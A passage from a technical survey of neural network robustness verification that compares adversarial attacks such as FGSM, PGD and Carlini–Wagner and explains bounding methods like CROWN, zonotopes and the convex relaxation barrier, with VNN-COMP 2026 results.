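where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and z₁ and z₂ therefore lie between −2 and 2. The two equations make the problem hard, because they link the ReLUs to each other. Lagrangian duality drops them and charges for breaking them. Choose any two numbers λ₁ and λ₂, known as multipliers, and minimise

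2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + λ₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) + λ₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂)

with all four variables free to move within their ranges. Whenever the equations hold, the added terms are zero and the expression equals the margin. Every real run of the network is thus still among the candidates, so the new minimum can't be higher than m_min. This fact is called weak duality, and it holds for every choice of multipliers.

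The new problem is easy because it splits into separate parts. With λ₁ = λ₂ = ½, the expression simplifies to

2.5 − |z₁|/2 − |z₂|/2 − x₁

which is at least 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. With both multipliers at zero, the result is the crude bound of −1.5. So the multipliers recover part of what the crude bound lost, but no choice of them gives more than −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the property is true and this method can't prove it. For a general radius r, the same multipliers give 2.5 − 3r, which is positive below r = 0.833. They therefore prove robustness up to two thirds of the true distance of 1.25.

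Dvijotham and colleagues apply this to feedforward networks with many layers and any activation function. They maximise the violation instead of minimising the margin, so their signs are reversed and their bounds are upper bounds. An algorithm adjusts the multipliers step by step to improve the bound, which is valid whenever the user stops. Verifiers from 2026 also use multipliers. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) sets some of them by a formula, which still gives a valid bound. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, at the optimum, a constraint's multiplier is zero unless the constraint is tight. The non-zero multipliers therefore show which constraints limit the bound.

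In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of which the −0.5 is an example. For ReLU and many other activation functions, the best multipliers give exactly the same bound as the best convex relaxation that encloses each activation function separately. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute this bound on image classifiers. Attacks still found only perturbations 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radii that the bound could prove safe.

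Such a gap could come from weak attacks or weak bounds. The attacks that Carlini and colleagues checked were on average about 12% from optimal, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the bounds, although their network was much smaller. Better multipliers of this kind won't close it. One alternative is to write each ReLU as quadratic constraints before adding multipliers, as *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) does. The limit that Salman and colleagues proved doesn't apply to semidefinite relaxations of this type.

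## Comparing attack methods as searches for a violation

Researchers have published dozens of attacks, each in its own notation. Definition 1 makes them comparable, because each is a search for an admissible x* that is close to x and produces the behaviour the attacker wants.

### Eleven attacks in one table

The table builds on the survey by Dreossi and colleagues, but gives the specific norm that each attack usually uses. Here d is the change x* − x, and t is a wrong label picked in advance.

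| Attack | Admissible x* | Distance | Target behaviour | Access | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Pixels from 0 to 1 | L2 size of d ≤ α | f(x*) = t | White-box | Smallest change |
| Fast gradient sign | Valid image | L∞ size of d ≤ α | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | White-box | Greatest loss |
| Saliency map | Valid image | L0 size of d ≤ α | f(x*) = t | White-box | Smallest change |
| DeepFool | Valid image | L2 size of d ≤ α | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | White-box | Smallest change |
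| Carlini–Wagner | Pixels from 0 to 1 | L0, L2 or L∞ size of d ≤ α | f(x*) = t | White-box | Smallest change |
| Projected gradient descent | Valid image | L∞ size of d ≤ α | Loss at x* ≥ β | White-box | Greatest loss |
| Expectation over transformations | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Average distance after random transformations ≤ α | Average log-probability of t ≥ β | White-box | Greatest average |
| Substitute model | Valid image | Size of d ≤ α | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Black-box | Depends on the attack used on the substitute |
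| Zeroth-order search | Pixels from 0 to 1 | L2 size of d ≤ α | f(x*) = t or f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Black-box, scores visible | Smallest change |
| DeepXplore | x made brighter or darker, or partly covered | Only changes of these kinds | Networks that agreed on x disagree on x* | White-box | Most neurons activated |
| Renderer-based search | Images that a renderer can draw | Distance between scenes | The whole machine violates φ | Renderer and simulator | Most varied failures |

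L-BFGS, the saliency-map attack and Carlini–Wagner have the same three constraints, except that the norm varies, and otherwise differ only in how they search. Szegedy and colleagues applied L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to their penalty formula. The saliency-map attack calculates how strongly each pixel affects each score, changes the most influential pixels, and repeats. Carlini–Wagner replaces the condition on the label with a term built from the scores, and minimises it with Adam, an optimiser also commonly used to train networks.

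The two black-box attacks aim at the same violations as the white-box ones, but have to manage without the network's gradient, the list of slopes that describes how its output responds to each input. A substitute-model attack queries the network on many inputs, trains a second network f_sub on the answers, attacks f_sub with any white-box method, and submits the result to the original. This works only if an input that changes the label from f_sub also changes the original network's label, a condition that Dreossi and colleagues write into the target behaviour. Zeroth-order search instead estimates each slope by nudging one input up and down by a small amount h:

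slope in direction i ≈ (score at x + h in coordinate i − score at x − h in coordinate i) / 2h

Estimating every slope once for an image with 3,072 colour values takes 6,144 queries.

Expectation over transformations and the methods in the last two rows address different problems. Expectation over transformations looks for an image that stays adversarial on average when someone rotates it, shifts it or photographs it again. DeepXplore compares several networks trained for the same task. It needs no labels, because if a harmless change makes the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. However, it misses any mistake that they all share. Renderer-based search treats a whole vehicle as the system, as in the braking example. Comparing its success rate with DeepFool's isn't meaningful, because the two methods search for violations of different specifications.

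Writing out the constraints also reveals two small errors in the survey by Dreossi and colleagues. They list fast gradient sign as a targeted attack in their table but as untargeted in their text. For renderer-based search, they want varied failures but require the distance between two scenes to be at most α. This allows identical scenes, so the constraint should require a distance of at least α.

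The table leaves out how much computation each attack needs and how often it succeeds, which people choosing an attack usually want to know. Picking random points in the L∞ ball would have the same constraints as fast gradient sign. Fast gradient sign calculates one gradient per image, while a thorough run of projected gradient descent may calculate millions.

### Deriving the gradient-sign step

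Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method in 2014, based on the observation that networks often behave almost linearly near an input. Write g₁, …, gₙ for the slopes of the margin m at x. For a small change d, the first-order Taylor expansion is

m(x + d) ≈ m(x) + g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ

In an L∞ ball of radius ε, each dᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so each term can be minimised separately. The lowest value of gᵢdᵢ is −ε|gᵢ|, which occurs when dᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to gᵢ. The best step under this approximation is therefore

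x* = x − ε · sign(g)

and the predicted fall in the margin is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Dreossi and colleagues give the equivalent form for a loss J, which the attacker wants to raise: x* = x + ε · sign(∇J).

Tiny changes to many inputs can lower the margin a lot because their effects add up. If the margin has a slope of size 0.1 for each of 3,072 colour values, changing one value by 1/255 in the right direction lowers the margin by about 0.0004, but changing all of them this way lowers it by about 1.2.

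DeepFool starts from the same expansion and asks for the shortest step, in L2 length, that brings the approximate margin to zero. With two classes this step is

d = −m(x) · g / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes a step toward each wrong class and takes the shortest. It then recalculates the gradients at the new point and repeats until the label changes.

In a ReLU network, the expansion of the margin is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off and the runner-up class stays the same. In the two-class network, suppose a search starts at (0.1, 0), close to the original input (0, 0). Both ReLUs receive 0.1 and are on, so B scores 2x₁ and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, or 2.3. Its slopes are −2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. A signed step of size 1 moves x₁ to 1.1, just outside the square of radius 1, and moving it back to the edge gives (1, 0). This single step reaches the true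 minimum margin, 0.5. DeepFool's step from (0.1, 0) is (1.15, 0), which reaches the nearest tie at (1.25, 0).

### Projected gradient descent

One large step can overshoot the point where a wrong class scores highest. Suppose the class's score is ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.3) for a single input x. This score rises until x = 0.3 and then falls. Starting at x = 0.1, where the score is 0.1, a step of 0.9 in the uphill direction lands at x = 1, where the score is −0.4. Steps of 0.1 reach the peak after two moves and then hover around it.

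Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps:

1. Pick a random starting point in P(x).
2. Calculate the slopes of the margin at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a small amount η in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. If a coordinate has left its permitted range, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. If the label is now wrong, return the point as a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of times.
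6. Start again from a new random point, up to a fixed number of restarts, and then give up.

The projection is this simple because an L∞ ball is a box. It works just as well for other boxes, such as those around reworded questions in safeNLP. Many versions raise the cross-entropy loss in steps 2 and 3 instead of lowering the margin.

### When the gradient is zero

Suppose the search in the two-class network starts at (−0.5, 0). Both ReLUs receive −0.5 and output 0, and a small change to either coordinate leaves them at 0. Both slopes are therefore zero, so step 3 doesn't move the point, and the search stays at (−0.5, 0) with a margin of 2.5 however many steps it takes.

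At radius 1 this does little harm, since the property is true. At radius 1.3 the property is false, because B scores 2.6 at (1.3, 0), but the search still doesn't move and finds nothing. Zeroth-order search also stalls, because small changes to the input around (−0.5, 0) never change the score. The original input is a bad starting point too, because both ReLUs receive exactly 0 there and most software sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to zero. The fast gradient sign method would therefore return the original input unchanged.

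Restarts solve the problem in this network. The search stalls wherever x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, a quarter of the square, and small steps from almost any other point lead to the smallest margin. The chance that ten random starts all fall in the flat quarter is about one in a million. In a larger network, nobody knows what share p of the starting points leads to a violation. The chance of missing the violation with R restarts is (1 − p)^R, so if p is 1 in 10,000, a search with 1,000 restarts still fails about 90% of the time.

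Gradients can also vanish because of the loss. If we multiply every score in the two-class network by 50, the labels stay the same and the margin at (0.1, 0) becomes 115. The softmax value of B is then about 10⁻⁵⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The slope of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero, even though the margin is steeper than before. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, had much the same effect. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works with the scores directly, broke this defence.

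Layers that output only −1 or 1 are worse still, since their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The traffic-sign networks at VNN-COMP contain such layers. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 tasks, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one, and no other tool settled any of them. One remedy is to calculate slopes using a smooth approximation of the layer, which Dreossi and colleagues describe as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

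Because each attack can miss violations that others find, researchers often run several. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack, a popular bundle, as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack. The two APGD attacks use projected gradient descent with an automatically adjusted step size. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss, and APGD-DLR uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same number. FAB searches for the nearest adversarial example, and Square Attack tries random square patches without using gradients.

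When a search fails in any of these ways, it reports "no counterexample found", just as it does when the property is true. A program can count the runs that ended with a gradient of exactly zero, but it has no such warning for a run that ended at a local minimum, where every small step raises the margin but a lower margin exists elsewhere.

### Counterexamples that strong attacks miss

To measure silent failure, someone has to know that a violation exists. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, planted violations deliberately, in order to test verifiers for false proofs. They built 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs and two classes, and gave each network ten inputs with a planted counterexample:

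1. Pick a random input and a correct label, then pick a point near a corner of its L∞ ball, with every coordinate changed by at least 98% of the radius.
2. Train the network to mislabel that point by a score difference of only about 0.01, so that no strong slope leads towards it.
3. At the same time, train the network to resist the adversarial examples that attacks find elsewhere in the ball, including those from the last 300 rounds.
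4. Discard the planted point if a strong attack can find a counterexample in the ball.

Step 4 used projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, followed by AutoAttack. For 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, neither attack found a violation, although the property was false and the search took up to five million gradient steps.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how far the planted points are from the nearest correctly labelled input. In one network with 25 inputs and radius 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026. If the mislabelled region were a cube extending that far in each direction, it would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the ball. The region's real shape is unknown, and it may extend further in some directions, but random starts have practically no chance of landing in it.

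Attacks do much better on ordinary networks, which nobody has trained to make their errors hard to find. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven attacks on small image classifiers and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. On average, it was between 2.04% and 4.65% farther away than the true nearest one, which they calculated exactly. The single attack that Carlini and colleagues checked was about 12% off, so running several attacks probably helps, although the networks were different.

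Unless P = NP, no attack can be both fast and reliable in every case. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L∞ distance is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers. Their argument uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can compute whether the conditions hold, so an attack that always found an existing violation quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the good average results, but someone whose attack fails can't tell whether their network is one of the hard cases.

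### Attacks inside verifiers

Many verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, run an attack before they attempt a proof. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 tasks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, and 1,182 of them had counterexamples.

The competition also shows how well a plain attack performs. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs projected gradient descent and then tries two quick methods of proof. Running on a machine without a graphics processor, it found 1,007 violations, 85% of the winner's total, but completed only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's 1,982. On these benchmarks, much more of the winner's advantage comes from proving properties than from refuting them.

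The totals are hard to compare directly because the tools entered different numbers of benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues count 17 for SuperSimple and 24 for α,β-CROWN, although according to SuperSimple's own entry, it took part in all of them. The tools' totals differ by 175 violations, 95 of which are in benchmarks for which SuperSimple has no listed result. Most of SuperSimple's total comes from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Without safeNLP, the totals are 345 for SuperSimple and 520 for α,β-CROWN.

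The table shows the number of violations found in some of the benchmarks. A dash means that no result is listed.

| Benchmark | Inputs | SuperSimple | SobolBox | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 203 | 662 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 126 | – | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 35 | – | 38 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 34 | 49 | 50 |
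| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | – | 12 | 12 |
| SoundnessBench | About 12,000 | 0 | – | 45 |

On ordinary image classifiers, the plain attack nearly matches the winner. It falls behind on the two benchmarks designed to be difficult. SAT ReLU encodes random 3-SAT problems as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, and the 2026 edition of SoundnessBench includes counterexamples planted to evade projected gradient descent. α,β-CROWN found 45 of those counterexamples. One plausible reason is that it divides the problem into smaller cases, which also narrows where a violation can be.

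SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, uses no gradients and treats the network as a black box. It works as follows:

1. Evaluate the network on a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers a box more evenly than random points do.
2. Select the regions where the outputs are highest or lowest.
3. Refine these with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate points moves towards the best ones found so far, and with a local optimiser.
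4. Check the resulting points, and others near them, for violations.

Covering the input space evenly works well when there are few inputs. SobolBox found more violations than SuperSimple on ACAS Xu and all 12 on the two-input TLL benchmark, but less than a third of those in safeNLP. A grid of a million points has about 16 points along each axis in 5 dimensions but fewer than two in 30, so even coverage quickly becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows.

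SobolBox also reports "unsat" when the range of outputs it has observed excludes a violation. Its description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". In the benchmark on image generators, other tools found violations in 12 of the 21 tasks. SobolBox found ten and was penalized for two incorrect results, which is consistent with it answering "unsat" on the other two. It was also credited with nine proofs there, one more than any other tool, because the rules accept an "unsat" that nobody refutes. An engineer who needs a guarantee can't treat these verdicts as proofs, though they are usually right. In LinearizeNN, for instance, SobolBox answered "unsat" on all 59 tasks that other tools proved.

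### The gap between surviving attacks and having a proof

Attacks and proofs each give an accuracy figure for a test set. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample. Certified accuracy is the share labeled correctly and proved robust. The true share of inputs that are both correctly labeled and robust lies between the two.

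*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports both figures for pairs of networks with the same architecture, using AutoAttack as the attack and α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The first network in each pair was trained on adversarial examples, and the second was trained so that proofs would succeed.

| Images and L∞ radius | First network: under attack | Second network: under attack | Second network: proved |
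|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For the networks trained for proof, the gap is between 0.66 and 3.31 percentage points. The paper gives the certified accuracy of the other networks as about zero, but it bases this on only the first ten images for each, none of which α,β-CROWN proved within 1,000 seconds. If those ten were a random sample, a true rate of 26% would produce no proofs about one time in twenty. The exact figure is uncertain, but on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 it is almost certainly far below 72%. This could mean that the network has many violations that AutoAttack misses, or that it is robust and the verifier is too slow to prove it. The results on ordinary networks make the second explanation more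 likely, but they don't show which explanation is true for any particular image.

The ranking of networks can even depend on which of the two figures is used. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the same paper compares its training method, AD-CERT, with an earlier one, CC-DIST. CC-DIST has higher accuracy under attack (69.97% versus 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% versus 65.20%).

The gap may include both counterexamples that the verifier finds after AutoAttack has failed and images that remain undecided. Ladner and colleagues report figures that separate these cases for six other networks, all trained for provable robustness. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and 4.99% of all tasks ran out of time. The share was highest for a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, which labelled 85.37% of the unaltered images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness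 for 60.28% of the images and ran out of time on 14.33%, which leaves 10.76% that were labelled correctly but have counterexamples. The network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

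## Proving there is no violation by bounding the output

A lower bound on the smallest margin has to hold for every input in P(x), so a verifier propagates the whole set through the network at once. Exact propagation takes too much computation for most networks, so after each layer the verifier keeps a relaxation, which is a set that contains every value the layer can produce and possibly others. If the margin is positive everywhere in the final set, φ is proved.

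Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, place this approach within abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for analysing ordinary programs. The aircraft industry uses Astrée, an analyser based on this theory, to look for run-time errors in C programs of up to a few million lines. The approach is sound by design but incomplete.

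### Intervals

The simplest such set is a box, which stores a lowest and a highest value for each number in a layer. Suppose a neuron computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Then

lowest z = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over the positive weights) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over the negative weights)

The formula for the highest z is the same with l and u swapped. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the range from l to u into the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). In the two-class network, let y₁ = ReLU(z₁) and y₂ = ReLU(z₂), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. On the square of radius 1, these rules confine each z to the range −2 to 2 and each y to the range 0 to 2, which gives the same crude, inconclusive bound as before, a margin of at least −1.5. For a general radius r, B's score is at most 4r, so interval bounds can prove robustness only for r below 0.625, half the true distance of 1.25.

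B cannot score 4, because z₁ and z₂ would both have to be 2, which requires x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Intervals miss this conflict because they store the ranges of z₁ and z₂ separately. This information is lost in the linear layer, before any ReLU is involved. If we move the original input to (3, 0), both ReLUs are on throughout the square and B equals 2x₁, which lies between 4 and 8, but intervals still give 2 to 10. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) point out in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the other relaxations they study treat linear layers exactly.

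Interval bounds take very little computation, roughly as much as running the network twice. But as Urban and Miné explain, each step can lose some precision, and the losses accumulate, so intervals tend to be of little use on deep networks not trained with them in mind.

### A triangle around each ReLU

A better method keeps formulas instead of ranges. Linear layers are easy to handle because a linear formula of a linear formula is also linear. A ReLU is also easy if it is stable, meaning its input z has the same sign throughout the set. Its output y is then z if z is never negative, or 0 if z is never positive.

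The difficulty is with unstable ReLUs, for which z ranges from a negative l to a positive u. The graph of the ReLU then has a bend, and the smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two sides follow the ReLU itself. The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which lies above the ReLU because the graph bends upwards. Rüdiger Ehlers used these three constraints in Planet, an early verifier. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the line has slope 2/4 and reaches zero at z = −2. This gives

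y ≤ z/2 + 1

Adding the two upper lines gives a bound on B's score:

B ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The margin is therefore at least −0.5. This improves on the interval bound because x₂ enters z₁ with a plus sign and z₂ with a minus sign, and so cancels. For a general radius r, the upper line is z/2 + r and B scores at most 3r, which gives the same certified radius as the best multipliers, 0.833.

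The remaining gap, between the line and the ReLU, is 1 − |z|/2. At (1, 0), where the true margin is smallest, both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, while both lines give 1.5. The bound on B is therefore 3, while the true score is 2.

### Working backwards through the layers

CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, organises this calculation so that it works for networks with many layers. It starts from the margin and substitutes backwards:

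1. Write the margin in terms of the last ReLU outputs. In the example, this is 2.5 − y₁ − y₂.
2. Replace each ReLU output by a line. For a lower bound on the margin, an output with a negative coefficient gets its upper line, and one with a positive coefficient gets a lower line. Here the result is 0.5 − z₁/2 − z₂/2.
3. Replace each z by its exact formula in terms of the previous layer. Here the result is 0.5 − x₁.
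4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Find the lowest value of this linear formula on P(x). Here it is −0.5, at x₁ = 1.

The last step needs no search because a formula gives the linear bound's lowest value. In an L∞ ball of radius r, this is the bound's value at the centre minus r times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a similar formula exists for other norm balls.

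CROWN requires l and u for every ReLU to draw the lines. It computes them layer by layer with the same procedure, treating each neuron's input as if it were the final output. A loose range in an early layer makes the triangles there larger, which loosens the ranges in the next layer. Salman and colleagues list this as one source of error and warn that it can be serious in very deep networks.

Step 2 also requires choosing a lower bound, because the triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and the substitution can use only one line. Any bound y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, because it is a weighted average of the two sides. CROWN sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. If z lies between −1 and 3, for example, α = 1 leaves an area of 2 and α = 0 leaves 6. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete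 Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the term "relaxation error" for the area between such lines and the ReLU.

The smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. Take the function ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1. It equals |x|/2, so its minimum is 0. With a lower line of slope α, the bound is

(α − ½)x ≥ −|α − ½|

Both of CROWN's choices give −0.5, while α = ½ gives the exact answer. α-CROWN finds such values by gradient ascent. It calculates how the bound changes with each slope and moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. Starting from α = 1, five steps of 0.1 reach ½. As with the multipliers, every α along the way gives a valid bound.

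α-CROWN also tunes the slopes behind the ranges l and u. *Closing the Loop* describes its bounds as competitive with those from linear programming, which is much slower, and the calculation runs well on graphics processors. It can't improve the two-class example, however. Both ReLU outputs enter that margin with a minus sign, so the bound never uses the lower lines.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers work forwards and carry a shape from layer to layer. A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which lies between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. An unstable ReLU adds a new unknown for the error:

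y₁ = z₁/2 + ½ + e₃/2, and likewise y₂ = z₂/2 + ½ + e₄/2

B's score is then 1 + e₁ + e₃/2 + e₄/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound matches CROWN's, but the lower bound is looser than necessary, since B is a sum of ReLU outputs and can't be negative. A zonotope encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, here z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the lower line must have the same slope as the upper one. Salman and colleagues attribute the better results of CROWN and DeepPoly, a similar method, to a lower slope that can be chosen separately.

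A star set adds linear constraints on the unknowns, so it can represent all three sides of the triangle. In the example, it gives the range 0 to 3. However, computing a range may require solving a linear programme. Among the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, and nnenum and NNV use star sets. NNV starts with a rough star-set analysis and moves to more precise ones only if that fails.

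### The limit of bounding each ReLU separately

These methods all approximate the solution to one linear programme, which minimises a linear formula under linear constraints. Its variables are the network's inputs and the values its neurons compute. Its constraints are the exact equations of the linear layers, the limits set by P(x), and three inequalities that confine each unstable ReLU to a triangle. Solving the programme exactly gives the tightest bound possible when each ReLU is relaxed separately.

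In the example, the optimum is −0.5. The programme allows x = (1, 0) with both ReLU outputs at 1.5, because each output lies inside its own triangle. No choice of slopes or of the multipliers from the earlier section on optimisation can exclude this point. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

Their experiments also show how much the barrier matters under different training methods. The table covers three digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is a bound on the robust error, the share of test images that the network mislabels or that have an adversarial example within the radius. The exact solver could run for up to an hour per image.

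| Training | L∞ radius | Errors found by attack | At most, exact solver | At most, linear programme | At most, quick linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first two networks, even the full linear programme fails to rule out a violation for a large share of images that the exact solver settles. For the third, the quick method is within four percentage points of the true value, 14.45%, so solving the full programme would improve the result little. The developers had trained this network using the same kind of bound, which somewhat reduced its accuracy on unaltered images.

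### Constraints that get past the barrier

The barrier depends on enclosing each ReLU using only its input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) keeps to one ReLU at a time but gets a tighter enclosure, and its fast algorithm beat the best possible result under the barrier. One way to do this is to look at the separate numbers that add up to z. On the square, neither x₁ nor x₂ is outside the range −1 to 1, so

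ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂

Adding these gives B ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. This is the true minimum, and it proves φ for the two-class network.

Multi-neuron constraints reach the same result by bounding several ReLUs together. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the two outputs add up to

y₁ + y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2

On the square, |z₁| + |z₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it is at most 2. The joint constraint is therefore y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, which rules out the false point where both outputs are 1.5. For a general radius r, the joint constraint gives B ≤ 2r.

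| Method | Bound on B's score | Margin at radius 1 | Proves robustness below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4r | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Separate triangles | 3r | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Joint constraint | 2r | 0.5 | 1.25 |

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss in bounds like the one from the triangles. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the possible ReLU inputs in a set that is too large, and functional loss comes from replacing the ReLUs with linear formulas on that set. In the example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), while the triangles assume a square with twice the area. Keeping the diamond makes the bound exact, so the whole loss was geometric. The paper's method keeps the corresponding shape in larger networks and tunes the slopes of the linear formulas to suit it.

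Geometric loss can be especially large for L2 balls because a box fits a ball poorly. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that when the inputs to a layer of n ReLUs form a ball centred at zero, enclosing the ball in a box can inflate the constant term in the linear bound by a factor of up to √n. If P(x) is the disc of radius 1, the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a disc of radius √2. Enclosing this disc in a box gives a lower bound of 0.086 on the margin, which is enough to prove the property. Bounding the ReLUs on the disc itself reduces the constant term from √2 to 1 and raises the lower bound to 0.5, the true minimum.

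Rewriting the network won't rescue the triangles. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds, however its designer arranges the weights. They then ask whether multi-neuron constraints remove the barrier for good. They don't, as the paper shows with a small example. A first layer turns a square of inputs into pairs (u₁, u₂) that include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1), and the rest of the network computes

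|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The true minimum is 1. But a convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. Any method that passes a convex set from each layer to the next therefore returns a lower bound of 0 or less. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large.

Constraints that span several layers at once could handle this case, but Mao and colleagues show that they still fail on some networks unless they span the whole network, because enough layers that pass their input through unchanged can always be inserted to separate the two parts. This result concerns the worst network rather than typical ones, so multi-neuron constraints may still be worth using. But a complete verifier needs something besides a convex relaxation, such as case splitting. They also prove that the strongest single-layer relaxation in the paper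 never needs more cases than the triangle relaxation does. They checked all their proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, since a layer with thousands of ReLUs has a huge number of possible groups. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* adds joint constraints for only some of the neurons and bounds the rest separately. Its bounds are never worse than those of the single-neuron method it starts from.

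### How far bounding goes without splitting

SuperSimple's results at VNN-COMP 2026 give a rough answer, because it proves properties only with CROWN and α-CROWN and never splits a problem into cases. It completed 544 proofs, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Part of the gap is due to coverage. On the benchmarks where SuperSimple has a listed result, α,β-CROWN completed 1,607 proofs, which raises SuperSimple's share to 34%. The table shows how much this share varies.

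| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 21 | 25 |
| Slanted digits | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| LinearizeNN | 14 | 59 |
| NN4Sys | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |

Bounding clearly doesn't depend mainly on network size. It settles nearly all the true properties of the MalBeWare networks, which have up to 1.5 million parameters, but a smaller share for the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 each. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, which probably leaves many more ReLUs unstable. The zeros are harder to interpret because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and may have run out of time on the larger image networks before it could fully tighten its bounds.

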